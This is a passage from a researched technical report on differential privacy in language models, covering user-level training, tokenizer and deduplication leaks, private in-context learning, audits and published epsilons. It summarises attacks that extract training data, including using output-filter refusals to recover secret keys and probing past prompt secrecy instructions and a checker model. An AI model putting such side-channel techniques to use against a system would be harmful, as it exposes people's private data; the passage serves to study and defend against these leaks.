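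Ideally, the unit of protection would be the secret itself. But then someone would have to decide where each secret begins and ends, and much of the appeal of differential privacy is that it doesn't require this. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend training language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public.

They do not dispute the mathematics, and they accept that training a model with differential privacy is better for its users than training the same model without it. They also accept that the guarantee works for secrets that stay within one person's text, such as a search history. In one of their examples, an employee of the energy company Enron emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague. She wrote none of the emails in the collection, but a guarantee for everything from one sender would cover her number as long as nobody quoted it in a reply,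 so the example is less damaging than it looks. The objection is therefore much stronger for group chats and workplace email than for search logs.

### Training with one person as the unit

Part of the reply to this objection is to protect people instead of sequences. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) advises developers that they may need a user-level guarantee, which covers all of one user's data, and possibly other safeguards. A guarantee for single records protects people unevenly, as the Enron emails show. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used about 240,000 of these emails, and the median sender had two while the busiest had 5,049.

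There are two main ways to train with a user-level guarantee. The developer can keep ordinary DP-SGD, cap the number of examples from each person, and add enough noise to protect that many examples together. Or the developer can sample people instead of examples at each step, average the gradients of each person's text, and clip each average to norm C, so that no person can shift the sum of the averages by more than C, however much they wrote.

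Chua and colleagues tried both on a small version of GPT-2 with about 125 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Sampling people usually gave slightly better results, with the following perplexities.

| Fine-tuning data | Unit | No privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 1 |
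|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | One sender | 18.6 | 28.3 | 33.4 |
| Summaries of books | One book | 24.1 | 27.0 | 27.3 |

Performance drops a lot for the emails and modestly for the summaries. These drops reflect the full effect of adding a privacy guarantee, because the comparison is with training that had none.

Charles and colleagues worked on a larger scale, fine-tuning a model of 350 million parameters on about 136 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They tried both sampling examples and sampling people at several values of epsilon, and in every setting the model predicted new text better than before fine-tuning. On Stack Overflow, sampling people did at least as well as sampling examples, with the clearest advantage when epsilon was small or computing power was plentiful. For a fixed amount of computing, results were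 best when each step used a little text from many people. At an epsilon of 4, it was better to increase the number of people per step to 512 before taking more than one example from each.

When sampling examples, the researchers had to choose the cap on each person's examples carefully. A high cap requires more noise for everyone to protect the few people who wrote a great deal, while a low one discards text. A cap near the median number of examples per person worked well. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Google's later summary of this research, Ganesh and Charles (2025) add that user-level training needs significantly more noise than training that protects single examples, and that the problem gets worse as models grow. Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so the effect on a large model remains uncertain.

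In the larger experiment, Charles and colleagues shuffled their data, but their privacy accounting assumed random sampling. They warn against reporting guarantees for sensitive data on that basis. In a second test, on news articles, they treated each web domain as a "user" and calculated privacy as if there were ten times as many domains as there were. The runs are good evidence of how the two methods compare, but nobody could rely on the stated epsilons as guarantees.

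None of this protects Alice if Bob wrote the text. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) goes further and assigns each email to its sender and all its recipients. Two datasets are neighbours if they contain the same emails between the same people and differ only in the text of emails involving one person. A developer could then promise users that the model would be nearly the same even if someone had replaced "the text of every email you ever sent or received".

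Because emails can involve several people, capping the number of emails per person means discarding a lot of data. In a toy example with four people and five emails, Bob is party to four of the emails. With a cap of two emails per person, the developer can use at most three of the five. Finding the largest usable set in a big collection is computationally hard, but a simple procedure that picks emails one by one did about as well as more elaborate versions in most tests.

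This guarantee covers Bob's question about custody, because Alice received it. It doesn't cover the conversation between Bob and Charlie. Brown and colleagues had pointed out this limit three years earlier for any unit built from a person's own conversations. The guarantee also depends on a reliable record of who took part in each exchange. Email has such a record, but a web page can be about anyone and has no list of the people whose secrets it contains.

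## Which stages of a model's life the guarantee covers

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an openly available language model on patients' letters with DP-SGD and announces that its new assistant is private with an epsilon of 2. That figure applies to the letters used in fine-tuning. A typical guarantee doesn't cover the tokenizer, the web text the original developer trained the model on, or the settings the hospital's engineers chose. It also doesn't cover the prompts, retrieved files and stored conversations that the assistant handles once in use.

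### Tokenizers, filters and training settings

A privacy accountant counts the steps of DP-SGD, but developers usually start using the data earlier, when they build the tokenizer. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build by merging the strings that occur most often in a large sample of training text. An unusual string that occurs often enough becomes a token, and anyone who downloads the tokenizer can read it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a string from one Reddit user's data that became a token in OpenAI's tokenizers.

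Companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check what they pay for. Tong and colleagues trained their own tokenizers on web text and tested whether an attacker could tell which datasets were used. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best attack ranked a dataset used in training above an unused one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing rare tokens weakened the attacks but made the tokenizer less efficient. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) presents an attack that does better, even when rare tokens are removed. Both attacks target whole datasets and work best on large ones, so they threaten a publisher's archive more than a single letter. Even VaultGemma, which Google pretrained privately, uses the same non-private tokenizer as Google's other models.

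*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that deduplicating data before private training can invalidate the privacy proof, even though it reduces memorization. DP-SGD's guarantee compares two datasets that differ in one record when training begins, but a deduplication filter decides whether to keep a record by looking at the others. Suppose a collection contains 50 texts that each resemble a certain letter but don't resemble one another. A filter that deletes all near-duplicates removes the 50 texts if the letter is present and keeps them if it is absent. The letter therefore changes 50 training records, and by group privacy its epsilon is up to 50 times the stated one.

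Such a pattern is unlikely to arise by accident, but an attacker who can add text to the collection can create it. Debenedetti and colleagues worked mainly with images but also extended the attack to language models. If the unit of privacy is a person, a developer can avoid the problem by removing duplicates only within each person's text, so that one person's data never affects whether another's is kept.

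Choosing training settings can also leak information about the protected data. Developers often try several learning rates (how far each update moves the parameters) and keep the best. If the trials use the protected data, their privacy loss adds to that of the final run, even if the developer deletes the trial models, because the chosen setting depends on their results. To find good learning rates for VaultGemma, Google made seven training runs for each combination of model size and noise level that it studied, but it did not report the privacy loss from these runs. A learning rate can carry only very little information about any one record, so the practical risk is probably small. Strictly, though, the published epsilon holds only if the developer fixed the settings beforehand or chose them using other data.

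### Private fine-tuning on ordinary pretraining

Most developers who use differential privacy for language models apply it only to fine-tuning. They start from a model pretrained on web text without differential privacy. That model has already learned grammar and a great deal about the world, so it has less to learn from the private data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that fine-tuning an image generator takes fewer steps, which reduces the privacy loss.

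Training a model without privacy before training it privately can greatly improve its accuracy. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares results on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Private training from scratch reached 39.2% accuracy at an epsilon of 8, while a model first trained without privacy on four billion web images reached 86.8% at an epsilon of 1.

Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless object to calling such models private, because the web contains personal data and a fine-tuned model can still reproduce what it memorized in pretraining. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with an epsilon of 0.1 and promises them privacy. When a customer called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, the model completes it correctly. The company replies that it has kept its promise, because the number came from a document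 he had submitted to the government years before. The company is fictional, but GPT-2 had memorized the phone number of a real Peter W.

He had published the number himself, but GPT-2's training data also included a log of several thousand chat messages whose writers probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them. In another case, a programmer reportedly uploaded a cryptocurrency wallet's key by mistake, and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot later gave it to a stranger, who used it to withdraw money.

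Defenders can reply that it is honest to offer the guarantee for the fine-tuning data alone. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk about Google's software for private training, Sinha (2026) limits the aim to "protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction attacks". The hospital could make the same limited promise to its patients. Their letters were never on the web, and the web text was accessible before anyone trained a model on it.

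Tramèr and colleagues anticipate two arguments of this kind. The first is that whoever put the information online caused the leak. They answer that a model spreads it to people who would never have found it, much as collecting a person's scattered details and posting them in one place does harm even if each detail was already public. The second is that the public only needs a better explanation of differential privacy. They answer that people already find differential privacy hard to understand, and would now also have to know which of their data counts as public. People who feel deceived may stop trusting differential privacy even where organisations apply it to all the data, as in a census.

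Neither side disputes the mathematics. The objection rules out calling the model private, but not saying that it limits what anyone can learn about a single letter in its fine-tuning data. In Google's technical report on VaultGemma, Sinha, McKenna and their colleagues also warn that private fine-tuning alone can create "a false sense of security".

Even the narrower sentence can mislead if the same information is in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. The guarantee compares a model fine-tuned with a letter to one fine-tuned without it, and both start from the same pretrained model. If the patient has told the same story on a public forum, the pretrained model may already encode it, and the guarantee does not cover that. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that the more the pretraining data resembles the private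 data, the better the fine-tuned model performs, but the less plausible it is that the pretraining data is harmless.

A developer can check for overlap with the pretraining data only if that data is public. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-J 6B, an old model, because its pretraining data is open and contains nothing from after 2020. The researchers could therefore choose fine-tuning text that was not in the pretraining data. Most companies don't disclose their pretraining data, so the hospital probably cannot do the same.

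Private fine-tuning doesn't erase much of what a model memorized during pretraining. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, adapted Pythia 1B to new data with several methods and values of epsilon, then checked which pretraining passages it could still reproduce word for word. With most methods, more than 460 passages often remained. Prefix tuning, which trains a small addition to the model's input and leaves the original parameters unchanged, removed the most, but about 430 passages remained at an epsilon of 0.1.

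### Prompts, retrieved documents and logs

DP-SGD protects only training data, not text that users enter later. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this directly. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 at epsilons of 2, 4 and 8, gave it 1,500 new passages, and tried to identify each one from the numbers the model computed internally while processing it. They identified every passage at every epsilon. Whoever runs the computer can see these numbers, and usually the prompt as well.

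Many assistants also search a collection of documents and copy relevant passages into the prompt. The hospital's assistant might quote from a patient's file it found this way, and the epsilon of 2 would not limit what it quotes. A guarantee for the files would have to limit how much each answer depends on any one file. It would also have to cover the search, since adding one file can push another out of the results.

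Differential privacy does not address who can read stored conversations, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. They add that the largest models make this problem worse, because people cannot run them on their own devices and must send their data to a cloud service. If the provider later trains on the conversations, they have a guarantee only if that training run is also differentially private.

Safeguards around a model can leak private information too. Some systems detect attacks by comparing each query with earlier queries from all users. Debenedetti and colleagues show that an attacker can use the resulting refusals to find out what other people have asked.

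Debenedetti and colleagues also examined filters that stop a model from repeating its training text. Such a filter has to consult the training text for every answer, so the rule that nothing done with a private model can weaken its guarantee no longer applies. Each refusal reveals that a passage was in the data. They used such refusals to determine the exact date on which GitHub Copilot's training data ended. They also recovered secret keys from the training data of a public language model and showed that this can work even if the model has not memorized the keys. A company that adds such a filter to a privately trained model as an extra precaution may therefore lose the privacy guarantee.

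### Guarantees for examples in the prompt

People can adapt a model without training it by placing solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The hospital might include 20 old letters, each labelled with the department that handled it, and then ask where a new letter should go. Users who can see the model's answers may be able to learn about the old letters.

Telling the model to keep the examples secret does not prevent this. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested two sets of secrecy instructions and a setup in which a second model checked every answer for leaks. The checker stopped crude requests to print the examples, but not a subtler test that revealed whether one particular example was in the prompt.

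Differentially private in-context learning limits the influence of each example on the answer. The simplest version is a vote.

1. The program divides the examples into separate groups, for instance 20 letters into ten pairs.
2. It puts the question to the model once per group, so each example can affect only one response.
3. It counts how many groups chose each label.
4. It adds Gaussian noise to every count and releases only the label with the highest noisy count.

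Replacing one example can change one group's vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. This change has length √2, and the program scales the noise to it. If nine of the ten groups agree, moderate noise will rarely change the result. If they split five to five, the noise largely determines the result, and the answer reveals little about any single example. A variant called product of experts limits how much each example can contribute, then adds up the log probabilities that the model gives each label.

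Counting votes doesn't work for free text, because the model rarely writes the same summary for two groups of examples. One method, embedding aggregation, converts the response for each group into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists and adds noise. The model then writes several candidates without seeing any private examples, and the program releases the one closest to the noisy average. Another method privately selects words that occur in many responses and has the model write an answer from them.

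A privately trained model can answer any number of questions with no further loss of privacy, but a private vote uses the examples again for every question, so the total epsilon grows each time. Choi and colleagues note that existing methods protect the answer to a single query. An epsilon "per answer" is therefore a weak guarantee if the hospital doesn't limit the number of questions.

### What two audits of these methods found

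Choi and colleagues tested the voting method and embedding aggregation with Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1. They tested voting on recognising subjective sentences and sarcasm, and embedding aggregation on summarising chats and answering questions about documents. In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested all four methods, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, on sorting news articles and questions by topic and on summarising chats and news. Both teams planted a canary among the examples and calculated an empirical epsilon from how reliably they could detect it. For the results below, they could see the noisy counts or averages, which an ordinary user cannot.

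| Stated epsilon | Choi and colleagues: all models and tasks | Xia and colleagues: voting, news topics | Product of experts, news topics | Embedding aggregation, chat summaries | Keywords, chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.91–1.23 | 1.94 | 1.90 | 1.41 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 1.41–1.72 | 3.95 | 3.76 | 2.84 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 1.95–2.16 | 7.92 | 6.75 | 5.65 | 6.73 |
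| 16 | not tested | 15.84 | 8.30 | 11.10 | 8.32 |

No value in the table exceeds its stated limit. The low values that Choi and colleagues found at epsilons of 4 and 8 are probably due to how they measured. They fixed the false positive rate at 10%, and at that rate even a fairly successful attack gives an empirical epsilon of only about 2. Even without noise, they measured no more than 2.81. Xia and colleagues used a calculation designed for Gaussian noise and came within about 1% of the limit for voting at an epsilon of 8. A strong attacker can therefore get close to the stated epsilon of 8 for this method.

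Xia and colleagues had corrected the noise in two of the methods before obtaining these results. Both methods exceeded their limits with the noise that the original designs prescribed. The voting method used a common formula that gives too little noise at large epsilons. At a stated epsilon of 16, the audit measured 17.3, although the results at 8 and below stayed within the limit.

The original design of embedding aggregation miscalculated the sensitivity. It assumed that replacing one example could move the average by at most 1, but the correct limit is 2 divided by the number of groups. The assumption is safe with two or more groups, but with only one, the program adds half the necessary noise. For chat summaries, Xia and colleagues then measured an epsilon of 1.50 when the stated value was 1, and 12.96 when it was 8.

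Few people would choose an epsilon of 16, or a single group for a method that relies on averaging, so these results don't show that ordinary uses exceed their privacy limits. But both mistakes were in the published designs, so a programmer who implemented them correctly would have reproduced the mistakes. Xia and colleagues also deliberately introduced a programming error, using the variance of the noise instead of the standard deviation. Their audit exposed the error by measuring an epsilon of about 9.6 when the stated value was 8.

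### Synthetic text

To avoid further privacy loss with every question, the hospital could use its letters once to produce artificial ones. For example, it could fine-tune a model on the real letters with DP-SGD and have the model write new ones. As with a privately trained model, later use of the artificial letters causes no further privacy loss, so the hospital can publish them, train other models on them without adding noise, or use them as examples in prompts. Choi and colleagues mention methods designed to generate private examples for prompts instead of adding noise to each answer.

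The guarantee for synthetic text has the same gap as the one for private fine-tuning, because the generator was usually pretrained without privacy protection. *SynBench* (2025), a set of tests for private text generation, describes the guarantee as conditional on the pretrained generator. The researchers searched for their "private" datasets in a large web collection similar to the text used to train Llama models. They estimated a relatively high overlap for PsyTAR, a collection of patients' comments on psychiatric drugs, and one generation method did especially well on that dataset. The quality of synthetic text may therefore come partly from the generator's pretraining data.

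On the same dataset, a classifier trained on private synthetic text was more vulnerable to membership inference than one trained directly on the real comments with the same epsilon. Synthetic text is therefore not automatically the safer choice. The result is consistent with the guarantee, because epsilon is only an upper limit on privacy loss and doesn't cover pretraining.

The guarantee also depends on the hospital not using the real letters again after generating the synthetic ones. If its staff compare the synthetic letters with the originals and keep the most realistic ones, this selection needs its own share of the privacy budget. A synthetic letter can still contain a real person's details if the generator learned them in pretraining or if they occur in many of the real letters.

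### Questions to ask when a model "is private"

1. Which dataset does the epsilon apply to, and what is the unit of privacy?
2. Did the developer start from a model that someone had trained without privacy? If so, on what text, and could it include copies of the protected data?
3. Did anyone use the protected data to build a tokenizer, remove duplicates, choose training settings or select synthetic text, and does the epsilon include those uses?
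4. Does the finished system still consult the protected data, for example through an output filter or a document search?
5. If the guarantee applies to answers, does the epsilon cover one answer or all the answers that users can obtain together?
6. Who can read the prompts and stored conversations, and will anyone train on them later?

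## Which deployed models state an epsilon, how large it is and what it allows

Few language models in use come with a published epsilon, and most of those that do are small. The largest group is in Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, where the models suggest the next word as someone types. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reported guarantees for more than 30 of these models, which Google had launched in at least 15 countries. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every Gboard language model that Google trains on users' text now has a guarantee. The models described in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 70B has more than ten thousand times as many.

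There is little public evidence of a privacy guarantee for the models behind general-purpose chatbots. Ted's main list of projects with published privacy parameters has no entry for Anthropic or OpenAI, and its entries for Google and Facebook don't include Gemini or Llama. The list also omits VaultGemma, which has an epsilon of 2 per sequence, so a model's absence doesn't show that it lacks a guarantee. In September 2025, Sinha and McKenna of Google called VaultGemma the largest open model fully pretrained with differential privacy. It has one billion parameters, so if they were right, no larger open-weight model at the time had a guarantee for its pretraining data.

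Private fine-tuning is harder for outsiders to detect. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on Google's software for private training, reports that Google has used the software internally to fine-tune models with several billion parameters. Customers can rely on a privacy guarantee for fine-tuning only if the developer publishes the epsilon, delta and privacy unit for the model they are using.

Some companies leave sensitive data out of training instead of stating an epsilon for it. Apple writes in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* that it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. If Apple keeps to this, the models need no epsilon for that data, but the promise doesn't cover personal details in text from the web.

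Google uses an indirect method to train the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. Its engineers use Gemini to write artificial phone messages and add typing errors. Small models, which Google has trained privately on what users type, then help pick the most realistic examples, and the larger model learns mostly from those. Further processing of a private output can't weaken its guarantee, so the small models' guarantee also covers the larger model, provided the selection uses nothing else from users. Xu and Zhang give no epsilon for the larger model.

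### The published values

The table shows deployments that involve language. The Gboard next-word figures come from Xu and Zhang's 2024 post, the VaultGemma figures from Sinha and McKenna, and the rest from Ted's list.

| Deployment | Epsilon | Delta | Unit of privacy | Where the noise enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, next-word models | 0.994 to 13.69 | 10^-10 | Everything from one user | Google's server |
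| Gboard, discovery of new words | 0.32 | 10^-10 | One word | Users' phones |
| Apple QuickType, discovery of new words | 16 | 0 | One user's data from one day | Users' devices |
| Microsoft, suggested replies | 4 | Below 10^-7 | Not stated, possibly one user's data from six months | Training |
| VaultGemma | 2 | 1.1 × 10^-10 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | Training |

Epsilons can be compared among the Gboard next-word models, but not between rows of the table. Only the first row's epsilon certainly covers everything a person contributed. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) defines neighbouring datasets by adding or removing all the training examples of one user. The second row's epsilon of 0.32 applies to a single word, and each user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days. Simple addition gives an epsilon of about 19 for all 60 words.

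QuickType's epsilon of 16 covers a system that learns which new words people are typing, not a trained model. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* explains that the device adds noise before it sends anything, and only for users who have opted in. This is called local differential privacy. It protects people from Apple as well as from outsiders, but it needs far more noise for equally useful results, so companies that use it tend to choose larger epsilons. Gboard's word discovery has an epsilon of 10 on the phone, which becomes 0.32 for someone who sees only the combined result. Apple also removes identifiers and shuffles the records, so its epsilon against outsiders would presumably be lower too.

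The figure of 16 is in doubt because Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an epsilon of 4 per contribution and a maximum of two contributions a day, for a daily total of 8. The two totals may describe different versions of the system. In either case the budget resets every day, and at 16 a day the cumulative epsilon would reach 480 after a month of daily contributions.

Even a single training run can have several epsilons. For Gboard, Google first calculates rho (ρ), the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, and then converts it into an epsilon for a chosen delta. The first Gboard model with a formal guarantee, a Spanish one from 2022, had a rho of 0.81. A standard conversion is

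ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

One conversion gives an epsilon of 9.4 at a delta of 10^-10 and 6.9 at a delta of 10^-5. Google used a tighter conversion and published 8.9 for the smaller delta. Ted's list uses the larger delta, so its range for the same Gboard models is 0.69 to 10.61 instead of 0.994 to 13.69. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) warns that readings of the same privacy accountant "can differ substantially".

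### What each epsilon allows an attacker

Seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a certain person's text was in the training data by at most e^ε. With an epsilon of 2, an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 88% sure, which is odds of 7.4 to 1. The table gives this limit for several epsilons, along with the limit for an attacker who starts at a chance of 1 in 1,000. The last column applies the two inequalities for membership tests from the first section. All the figures leave out delta, which is too small to matter here.

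| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 0.1% | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 98% | 5.2% | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% | 99.97% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 96% | over 99.99% |

At an epsilon of 1, an attacker learns little about whether a person's data was in the training set. An epsilon of 8 allows an attacker who starts at 50% to become nearly certain, so the guarantee provides almost no proven protection against revealing membership.

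These limits are for the worst algorithm that satisfies a given epsilon. The limits for DP-SGD and its relatives can be much lower, as the Spanish Gboard model shows. Its noise is Gaussian, so the attacker's task is as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are √(2ρ) standard deviations apart. With a rho of 0.81 the distance is 1.27, and an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most about 15% of the people in the data. The published pair, an epsilon of 8.9 and a delta of 10^-10, would permit 99.99%. Both limits hold against every attacker, but the first is lower because it takes into account that the noise is Gaussian. For 1.86, the highest rho that Ted lists for a Gboard model, the same calculation gives about 35%.

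Publishing only an epsilon and a delta makes the model look less private than the developer could prove, as with the image classifier that Gomez and colleagues examined. The developer could publish the whole privacy curve or a parameter such as rho without further computation, since the privacy accountant has already produced it.

### Why developers accept large values

Strong guarantees need a lot of noise, but noise disrupts learning less when more contributions share it. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* measures this with the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise on the average gradient instead of on the sum. For Gboard, Xu and colleagues compared training with at least 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to training with 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. The ratio is about 0.0011 in both cases, and the finished models were about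 equally accurate. The second run has a much stronger guarantee because the privacy calculation depends on the noise multiplier, but it needs 13 times as many phones in every round.

In Gboard's training, each phone computes an update from its own text, and the privacy guarantee weakens every time the same phone takes part. Google can't always find enough users to keep repeat participation low. With about a million users and 6,500 phones per round, a phone can sit out at most 153 rounds before Google needs it again, so it could take part about 20 times over 3,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are difficult to achieve with a group of that size.

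In Brazil, where Gboard has many more users, Google used over 12,000 phones per round and let each one take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. The resulting Portuguese model has an epsilon of 0.994. Spain has fewer users, and its model reached an epsilon of 3.42 after Google changed the training algorithm. According to Xu and Zhang, Gboard's private models were at least about as useful in live tests as earlier models without a guarantee. Google had first trained these private models on public web text, which the epsilon doesn't cover.

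Larger models are much harder to train privately. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, with up to 778 million parameters and at 18 noise levels. They then estimated the best way to allocate a given amount of computing. With 10^22 arithmetic operations and 100 million people in the data, the best private model would have about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.

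With text from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, more computing barely improves the predictions beyond about 10^20 operations, at which point the best model has 114 million parameters. Doubling epsilon also helps less each time unless the developer adds computing or data. McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model well would take text from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10, which they call generous, and about 10^23 operations. These figures are extrapolated from small models, but Sinha and McKenna found that such extrapolations closely predicted VaultGemma's final training loss.

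One of their results counts against very large epsilons. Even at an epsilon of 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of training text to model size was closer to the ratio for an epsilon of 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training. A developer who raises epsilon that far loses the meaningful guarantee but still has to design the training around the noise.

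DP-SGD is also slower. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* cites earlier measurements in which one pass over the data took 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training. Sinha and McKenna estimate that private pretraining now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Private fine-tuning reduces accuracy less. *From Models to Services* (2026) finds that it comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks, although the Enron results of Chua and colleagues show that it doesn't always.

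Khavkin and Toch's *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* surveyed 140 commercial and governmental uses of differential privacy, most of them not language models. The median epsilon was 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, compared with 0.1 in academic papers. The survey converted repeated data collection to an epsilon per day, so some of these values would be far higher over a year. Organisations gave reasons for their choices including regulation, usefulness and common practice, and some choices were arbitrary.

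### Models with the same epsilon can leak different amounts

Two developers can train the same model on the same data with the same epsilon and get models that leak very different amounts of that data. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Empirical Privacy Variance* by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Enron emails and Llama 2 on TOFU, a collection of invented author profiles. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, adjusting the noise to keep epsilon and delta the same. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting new text, to exclude those that leak little only because they learned little. Then they tested how well each remaining model could reproduce secrets, such as an employee's phone number or the genre in which an invented author writes.

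At an epsilon of 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B gave the correct genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for very few. The differences grew with epsilon, model size and the amount of text about each secret. Chance had a much smaller effect than the training settings. Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates tended to increase memorization, so a developer who tunes these settings for accuracy will often increase leakage without changing epsilon.

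The most striking result comes from a dataset that Hu and colleagues had enlarged fourfold by paraphrasing, so each secret was in several examples, while the guarantee covers one example at a time. By group privacy, an epsilon of 8 for one example becomes 32 for four, which is too large to limit anything. The experiment therefore shows that epsilon is a poor guide to how much a model will repeat when secrets recur, as they do in most real text, but it doesn't show a model leaking as much as its guarantee allows for a single example.

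Suppose a regulator tests a model with an epsilon of 8, finds that it leaks very little, and sets 8 as the standard. Another developer could meet that standard with different settings and release a model that leaks a lot. According to Hu and colleagues, even a model with a smaller epsilon could leak more than the one the regulator tested. They conclude that test results for one model can't certify an epsilon for others. The regulator could still rely on the mathematical limit, but at 8 that limit barely restricts what an attacker could learn about whether a given record was in the training data.

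### Whether an epsilon near 8 or 10 is worth having

How much protection an epsilon gives depends largely on how hard the secret is to guess. A model that never saw the nine-digit number from the first section would print it about once in a billion tries. For a model that did see it, the chance per try is at most about 3 in a million at an epsilon of 8, and about 22 in a million at an epsilon of 10. That is a meaningful guarantee, and it requires no assumption about the attacker. But for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone was a patient at a certain clinic, the same epsilons guarantee almost nothing.

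The protection for the number is also fragile. If it occurs in two units, an epsilon of 8 becomes 16 and the limit rises to 0.9%. With three units there is no useful limit left. Repeated attempts have a similar effect, because a million tries would give even a model that never saw the number a 0.1% chance of printing it, and at an epsilon of 8 a starting chance of 0.1% can grow to near-certainty. (The attacker would still have to recognise the right answer among a million.)

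Those who defend large epsilons argue that models leak less in practice than the guarantee allows. Xu and Zhang point to audits suggesting that private models may be more private than their worst-case guarantees imply. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* notes that DP-SGD protects against an attacker who holds the model's parameters, whereas a deployed model often reveals only its answers. McKenna and colleagues mention earlier studies in which even epsilons above 1,000 were effective against attempts to reconstruct training data.

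These are good reasons to prefer a model with an epsilon of 10 to one with no guarantee. But most of them rest on the failure of known attacks, and differential privacy was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary. Hu and colleagues' results also make it risky to apply that evidence from one model to another. The better way to defend a large epsilon is to give the full curve, which limits an attack's true positive rate at each false positive rate. Google described its Spanish keyboard model with an epsilon of 8.9, but it could have guaranteed a limit of 15% true positives at 1% false positives for everything a person typed. That is a substantial guarantee, and much stronger than an epsilon of 8 stated alone for single sequences.

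The labels in common use don't reflect these differences. Xu and Zhang write that a machine learning model's guarantee counts as "reasonable" at an epsilon of 10 and "strong" at 1, if delta is small. These thresholds are a convention among practitioners, not a mathematical result. Gboard's highest epsilon, 13.69, is above the threshold for "reasonable".

### Official guidance and a public registry

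The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025. The guidelines come with flow charts, interactive tools and sample code that show how different amounts of noise affect privacy and usefulness. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, says in NIST's announcement that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," and that organisations have to answer the question again for every use.

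A public registry could at least show organisations what epsilon others have chosen. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed an "epsilon registry" in 2019, in which organisations would describe their deployments. OpenDP, an open-source project based at Harvard, runs a first version, which went online in September 2025. In a draft report, *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025), NIST proposed to host the registry, and it took comments until December. The group was still revising the draft in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (Howarth, 2026) gave a planned launch date of around August 2026 for NIST's version, but Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* describes NIST's final decision as pending.

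In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) filled a prototype registry with 21 deployments and watched 16 practitioners use it. The practitioners tended to think better of deployments with more published detail, which gives organisations a reason to disclose. They also worried that an entry could attract regulators' attention and that popular but poor choices might become the standard.

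Under Howarth's plan, the registry's editors check whether entries are complete but do not judge the quality of a deployment. Nanayakkara and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. The lowest requires neither an epsilon nor a unit of privacy, and the second requires both. Only the third asks for an exact definition of neighbouring datasets and an account of how the privacy losses add up, which a reader would need in order to check the epsilon.

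## Whether the proof describes the training that was run

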